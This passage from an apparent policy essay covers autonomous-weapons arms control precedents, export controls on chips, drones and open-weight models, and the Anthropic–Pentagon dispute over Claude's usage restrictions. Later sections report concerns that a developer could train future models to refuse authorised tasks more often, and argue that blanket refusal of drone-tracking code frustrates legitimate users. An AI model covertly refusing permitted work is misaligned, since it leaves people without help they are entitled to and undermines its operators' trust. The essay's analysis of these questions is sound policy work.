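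Armies also gave up relatively little by renouncing gas, because it drifts with the wind and trained soldiers can protect themselves against it. They want autonomous drones much more, because these can keep attacking when jamming cuts the radio link.

### Anti-personnel mines

Mines are more like cheap drones, because they are inexpensive, widely useful and possible to make at home. The 1997 treaty bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, but it has no standing inspectorate. Its members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal export trade has almost disappeared, even though Russia, China and the United States did not join.

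Armed groups responded by making their own mines. In the late 2010s, improvised mines, laid mostly by such groups, caused more recorded casualties than factory-made ones. The treaty also bans improvised mines that are set off by a person's presence or contact, but most of the people laying them ignored it. This experience is probably the best available guide to what a ban on autonomous weapons would do. It would greatly reduce supply from factories but have little effect on supply from workshops. Autonomous drones are still harder to make than mines, so losing factory supply might hold armed groups back for longer.

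The mine treaty also shows that countries may leave a weapons ban when a threatening neighbour hasn't joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that staying in would give an advantage to Russia, which never joined and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine could not do the same, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

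These are the law-abiding states that critics of a ban have in mind, and they left the mine treaty when obeying it began to look dangerous. A treaty on autonomous weapons would put them in the same position from its first day, because Russia opposes it and already uses the drones. However, about 160 states remain in the mine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia and decided to stay.

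### Blinding lasers

Campaigners' favorite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, because governments agreed on it before any army had used the weapons widely. The ban is a CCW protocol adopted by consensus in 1995, and Russia, China and the United States have all joined it. It prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and transferring them to "any State or non-State entity". If states copied that wording, it would close a gap in the Geneva drafts.

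No army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in battle since. A Chinese company that had offered one for sale in 1995 later stopped making it. The protocol has no inspectors and doesn't prohibit production, so its record suggests that a simple rule can hold without verification.

But armies had little reason to break the protocol. They could keep the lasers they valued, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and permanently blinding a soldier has little military advantage over shooting him. The protocol also had no effect on civilian devices. American pilots report more than 10,000 incidents a year in which someone on the ground points a laser, usually a handheld one that anyone can buy, at an aircraft. These incidents seldom cause lasting injury, but they show that banning a military weapon does little to stop people from misusing similar civilian devices.

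### A duty to stop private builders

Governments could also require one another to act against armed groups and individuals without giving up any weapons themselves. The model is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution forbids all UN members to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to make it a crime for such actors to obtain these weapons and to guard and control the related materials.

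The resolution already covers drones, but only those specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kallenborn proposes treating large autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but this wouldn't automatically bring them under the resolution, because the resolution lists the three types by name. The Security Council would have to adopt a new resolution or amend the old one.

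A UN Security Council resolution aimed at keeping autonomous weapons from terrorists may be more achievable than a treaty. It would leave national arsenals alone, and Russia has proposed wording about terrorists acquiring such weapons. The Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from its five permanent members, whereas the Geneva talks need everyone's consent. But the states building most of the weapons could continue to do so, and stolen or leaked weapons would remain a source of supply.

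The precedent also has weaknesses. Nearly every state has reported to the committee that monitors Resolution 1540, but many still lack some of the required laws, and the resolution sets no penalty for states that do nothing. Its controls are easier to apply to uranium, which few people have a reason to own, than to camera drones. A government that defined the offence too broadly could prosecute a student for a search-and-rescue project.

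A similar duty would have the least effect where armed groups are strongest. Mali could make it a crime to build an autonomous drone, but its police can't enforce the law in areas where JNIM operates. The duty also might not have covered the Kargu drones in Libya. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state, and the side that had the Kargus was fighting for the recognised government. The arms embargo on Libya had not stopped the drones from being delivered.

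In countries with working police forces, the duty could help investigators intervene earlier and cooperate across borders. Much of the legal basis already exists. Since 2001 another binding resolution, 1373, has required states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and most countries have laws on explosives. A new resolution would mainly require governments to look for autonomous weapons in particular, before a builder has obtained the explosives that would make those laws apply.

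## Can controls on chips, drones and AI models keep them out of weapons?

To stop a builder before the laws on explosives apply, a government would have to restrict the computer, the drone or the image-recognition model. Controls on computers and drones can make a large supply more expensive and less reliable, which matters to an army or armed group that loses drones every week. They do little against a builder who needs only a few, and controls on models that anyone can already download do even less.

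### Small computers and data-centre chips

American export rules for AI chips are designed around data centres. Gupta and Reddie explain that the October 2022 controls, meant to slow China's military modernisation, cover chips that exceed set limits on processing power and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. These limits suit the training of large language models, which takes thousands of chips working together, whereas a drone carries one small computer that runs an already trained model. Gupta and Reddie estimate that the Nvidia computers on Ukrainian drones are about a fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many gaming computers.

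The rules for data-centre chips have since loosened. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers, with quotas for those in the middle. Within four months the new administration said it would rescind the framework, and in December 2025 it allowed sales of the H200 chip to approved customers in China. Looser rules could matter a great deal for Chinese language models, but not for cheap drones, which do not need data-centre chips.

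The rules for Russia differ because they depend mainly on where the goods are going. Since February 2022 the United States and its allies have restricted exports to Russia of most electronics with military uses, including chips far too weak to count as advanced. Nvidia stopped selling there that March. The type of computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was therefore not on sale in Russia, but Ruberry notes that it was available through resale markets. Nvidia confirmed that it made such computers, but this doesn't show who resold them.

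Resale is hard to police because the maker isn't involved in it. Nvidia can refuse a suspicious bulk order, but it sells through distributors to robot companies, universities and hobbyists in dozens of countries, and any of them can resell a computer. In 2025, American legislators proposed requiring advanced chips to report their location. That is feasible in a data centre, which has a permanent network connection, but much less so in a drone that flies without one.

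Trade figures suggest that the controls on Russia have raised its costs more than they have cut its supply. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russian imports of goods used on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the restrictions. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere.

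A rise of 87% would not make guided drones a bad purchase. Suppose a drone costs $500 without a computer and the computer costs $300. At eight attempts per target, which is within the range Bondar found for drones without AI guidance, unguided drones cost $4,000 per target. Guided drones that need two attempts cost $1,600. If the computer's price rises by 87%, to $561, the guided drones cost $2,122, still little more than half as much as the unguided ones. (The two base prices are invented, and the attempts are Ukrainian figures for terminal guidance, not for drones that choose their own targets.)

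Stricter licensing of small computers everywhere would slow some buyers, but it would affect many more civilians than weapon builders. Suppose customers order a million a year, 10,000 of them for illegal weapons. A check that stopped 90% of the illegal orders and wrongly held up 5% of the others would stop 9,000 orders and delay 49,500 legitimate ones, such as those for farm robots and university projects. Checking only bulk orders would be much less burdensome, and it would affect the buyers who worry Russell most, those who want thousands.

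### Drones and their parts

Two international agreements cover drone exports, and neither was designed for small drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987 and now with 35 members, applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. That limit was sensible for keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. A quadcopter that carries a few kilograms for a few kilometres falls far below it. The regime's looser controls cover long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, but Iran, which designed the Shahed, isn't a member.

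The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. It has 42 members, including Russia, but China has never joined. Its list includes some civilian drones, depending on how long they can fly and whether they can cope with strong gusts, but leaves out many ordinary camera drones. The list isn't legally binding, and each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. Members update the list by consensus, which lets Russia block changes, so since 2022 the United States and several allies have introduced some new controls through matching national rules instead.

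China's absence matters because the country makes most of the world's small civilian drones and many of their parts, so its own rules have more effect than either agreement. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for some drones and for parts such as certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. It also forbids exporters to ship any civilian drone they know is meant for military use. DJI, the largest Chinese manufacturer, had already suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022.

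Chinese drones and parts still reached the war in enormous numbers. In 2024, the first full year of the new rules, Ukrainian manufacturers relied heavily on Chinese components. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. China denied favouring either side. If Zelensky was right, the controls had some effect, but whom they restricted depended on China's choice of partners rather than on who was likely to misuse a drone.

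Controls aimed at a single company can work quickly. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio depended on a Chinese battery supplier and had to limit its customers, including American police and fire departments, to one battery per drone for several months. Such pressure also encourages manufacturers to find substitutes. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 attack drones built from Ukrainian components.

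The effect on armed groups is harder to judge because it is still unclear where those in the Sahel buy their drones. But these groups need constant replacements, so a control that only delays deliveries could reduce their attacks. A lone attacker who wants one drone would just have to wait.

Manufacturers can also limit where their drones fly. DJI's drones used to be unable to take off near airports and other sensitive sites unless the company unlocked them. In January 2025 DJI replaced these restrictions in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said waiting for permission had delayed legitimate flights, including life-saving work by emergency services. The old system probably prevented many careless flights, but it was voluntary and covered only DJI's products. Russell's proposed built-in kill switches would also disrupt legitimate flights, and anyone who learned to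 trigger them could ground a rescue team's drones as well as a terrorist's.

### Models that anyone can download

An AI company has much more control over a model if it never releases the weights. People who use a hosted model send their requests to the company's computers, so the company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. If the developer later deletes the original, existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

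Image-recognition models are also hard to control because the ability that makes them dangerous is usually the one that makes them useful. A car's detector has to recognise pedestrians, and a rescue drone's has to find people from above, so neither could do its job if developers removed the ability to detect people. By contrast, a chatbot's developer may be able to leave information about nerve agents out of the training data without making the chatbot worse at most of its work.

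Licences set legal conditions on how people use a downloaded model. Many open-weight models come with standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that allow any use, including military use. The usual definition of open-source software rules out licences that forbid particular fields of work. Meta's terms for its Llama language models were stricter and prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications".

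Meta's general terms for Llama banned military uses, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the Chinese military, had used an early version to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although the general ban remained. A licence like Meta's can deter a company with assets to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign army or an armed group. It might also leave a civilian demining organisation unsure whether it may use the model.

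A researcher who stops contributing has little influence over what others do. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the most widely used families of object detectors, had given up computer-vision research by early 2020 because of its military uses and effects on privacy. Other developers released an improved version of his detector about two months after he announced this.

### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

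Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy has focused on the wrong models. They use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. The clearest example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By a rough estimate, training a small detector might take 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ operations, at least ten million times fewer. The January 2025 framework extended controls to trained models but exempted those whose weights were already public.

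Their second, political argument is that officials never defined what it would mean to turn an AI system into a weapon, so nobody had to show that relaxing a threshold was safe. When the Commerce Department withdrew its framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss which weapons the rules had been preventing. Rules based on computing power also give the few companies that own most of it a large say in what counts as dangerous.

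The first argument is convincing for cheap drones, whose models are tiny. It is less convincing as a criticism of the executive order, which was mainly aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and at cyberattacks. Large language models might well help with those, so the order didn't fail just because it missed small drone models. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power is relevant, but object to using it as a substitute for testing what a system can do.

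One proposal would count a system as weaponized if somebody deliberately used it to cause harm or gain a military advantage, or if it could be used that way immediately or after cheap modifications. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find tanks would not count. Independent evaluators would test systems on realistic tasks, such as recognising military targets when a sensor is degraded, and regulators would adjust export controls to match the results.

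Their definition is hard to apply when the targets are people. Wenus's people-chasing drone suggests that even a car's pedestrian detector could count as weaponizable. Regulators would then have to either restrict a model that carmakers everywhere use or exempt the ability that a terrorist is most likely to want. Tests would clarify the danger but not make it easier to control. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the tests and that organisations with privileged access to testing could gain an advantage.

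Restricting access is more promising for specialised military data. Few civilians need thousands of labelled pictures of the radars on a particular class of warship, so restricting these would do them little harm. Ukraine already keeps some of its battlefield data classified. Such restrictions could slow an army or armed group that wants to attack specific equipment, though not for long if its opponents' vehicles are easy to photograph.

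### What AI companies forbid

Several of the largest AI companies used to exclude weapons or military work altogether. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract, and published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

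Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on goals including national security. Their argument assumes that a company's refusal weakens its own country more than it restrains an adversary. Maven gives that some support, since others continued the work after Google withdrew.

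OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril on defence against drones. Its role in the Pentagon's swarm contest, translating commanders' speech without authority over targeting, shows how much military work the remaining ban can allow. Meta made its exception for American defence agencies in November 2024, so all three companies relaxed their positions within about 13 months.

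The companies' rules are strictest for ordinary customers of hosted models, whose requests the companies can block. But they have trouble recognising dangerous requests. In the August 2026 evaluation, models wrote software that made a consumer drone follow a person, which a skier or film-maker might also want. Refusing every such request would frustrate many of these users but only inconvenience a weapon builder, who could use a downloaded model instead.

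### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also demand that a company drop its restrictions. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its restrictions, and the Pentagon has since excluded the company from defence work.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users came to permit analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions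 but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that Claude would make too many mistakes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This objection would weaken as models improved, unlike the Red Cross's objection to any autonomous weapon that targets people. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its founding purpose, so the dispute wasn't purely technical. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

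The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers they appoint, not a supplier, should decide how to fight, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, officers would understandably object, since they might need an answer in the middle of an attack.

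Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive's reported question about Claude's use in a military operation caused further friction. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The Congressional Research Service connects the dispute to reports that American forces used Claude to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

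On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke a law for compelling companies essential to national security. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company.

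#### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The results conflict.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
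| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |
| Position in November | Closed in the district court | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, without first giving the company a chance to respond. Lin also ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change, shut down or see into a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

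The appeals court majority in Washington was more worried about how Anthropic would design its models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

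The two courts' views of the technical risk are partly compatible. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon is already using, but it trains every replacement and could train a future one to refuse certain tasks more often. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would probably notice an obvious change, though perhaps not one that appeared only in rare situations. The courts disagree about whether the government was retaliating.

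Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that an essential supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful uses. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings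 that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

#### Did the restriction keep Claude out of weapons?

Anthropic's restriction probably had little direct effect on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model in an autonomous weapon. The restriction was only a contract term, which Anthropic could not enforce technically or monitor directly. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The drones that may already choose their own targets seem to run small object-detection models, which are not part of the dispute.

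The restriction could matter more for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a group of drones, which is work for a language model. Even there, a customer refused by one company can mostly go to a competitor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, by Wei and Shu (2026), advises armed forces to design their systems so they can replace any supplier's model and keep control of the rules themselves. The paper promotes its authors' own design and doesn't test it, but the advice is practical. An army that followed it could ignore a supplier's restrictions more easily, unless every capable supplier imposed the same ones.

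The dispute has had effects well beyond weapons. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other civilian agencies had cut off their staff's access to Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to set no restrictions, as Anthropic's lawyers warn, or that they should settle the terms before the military comes to depend on their technology.

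Congress could set the limits instead. It already requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on how reliable a military AI model must be. Such a law would apply to a small detector the Pentagon trained itself as well as to Claude, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.
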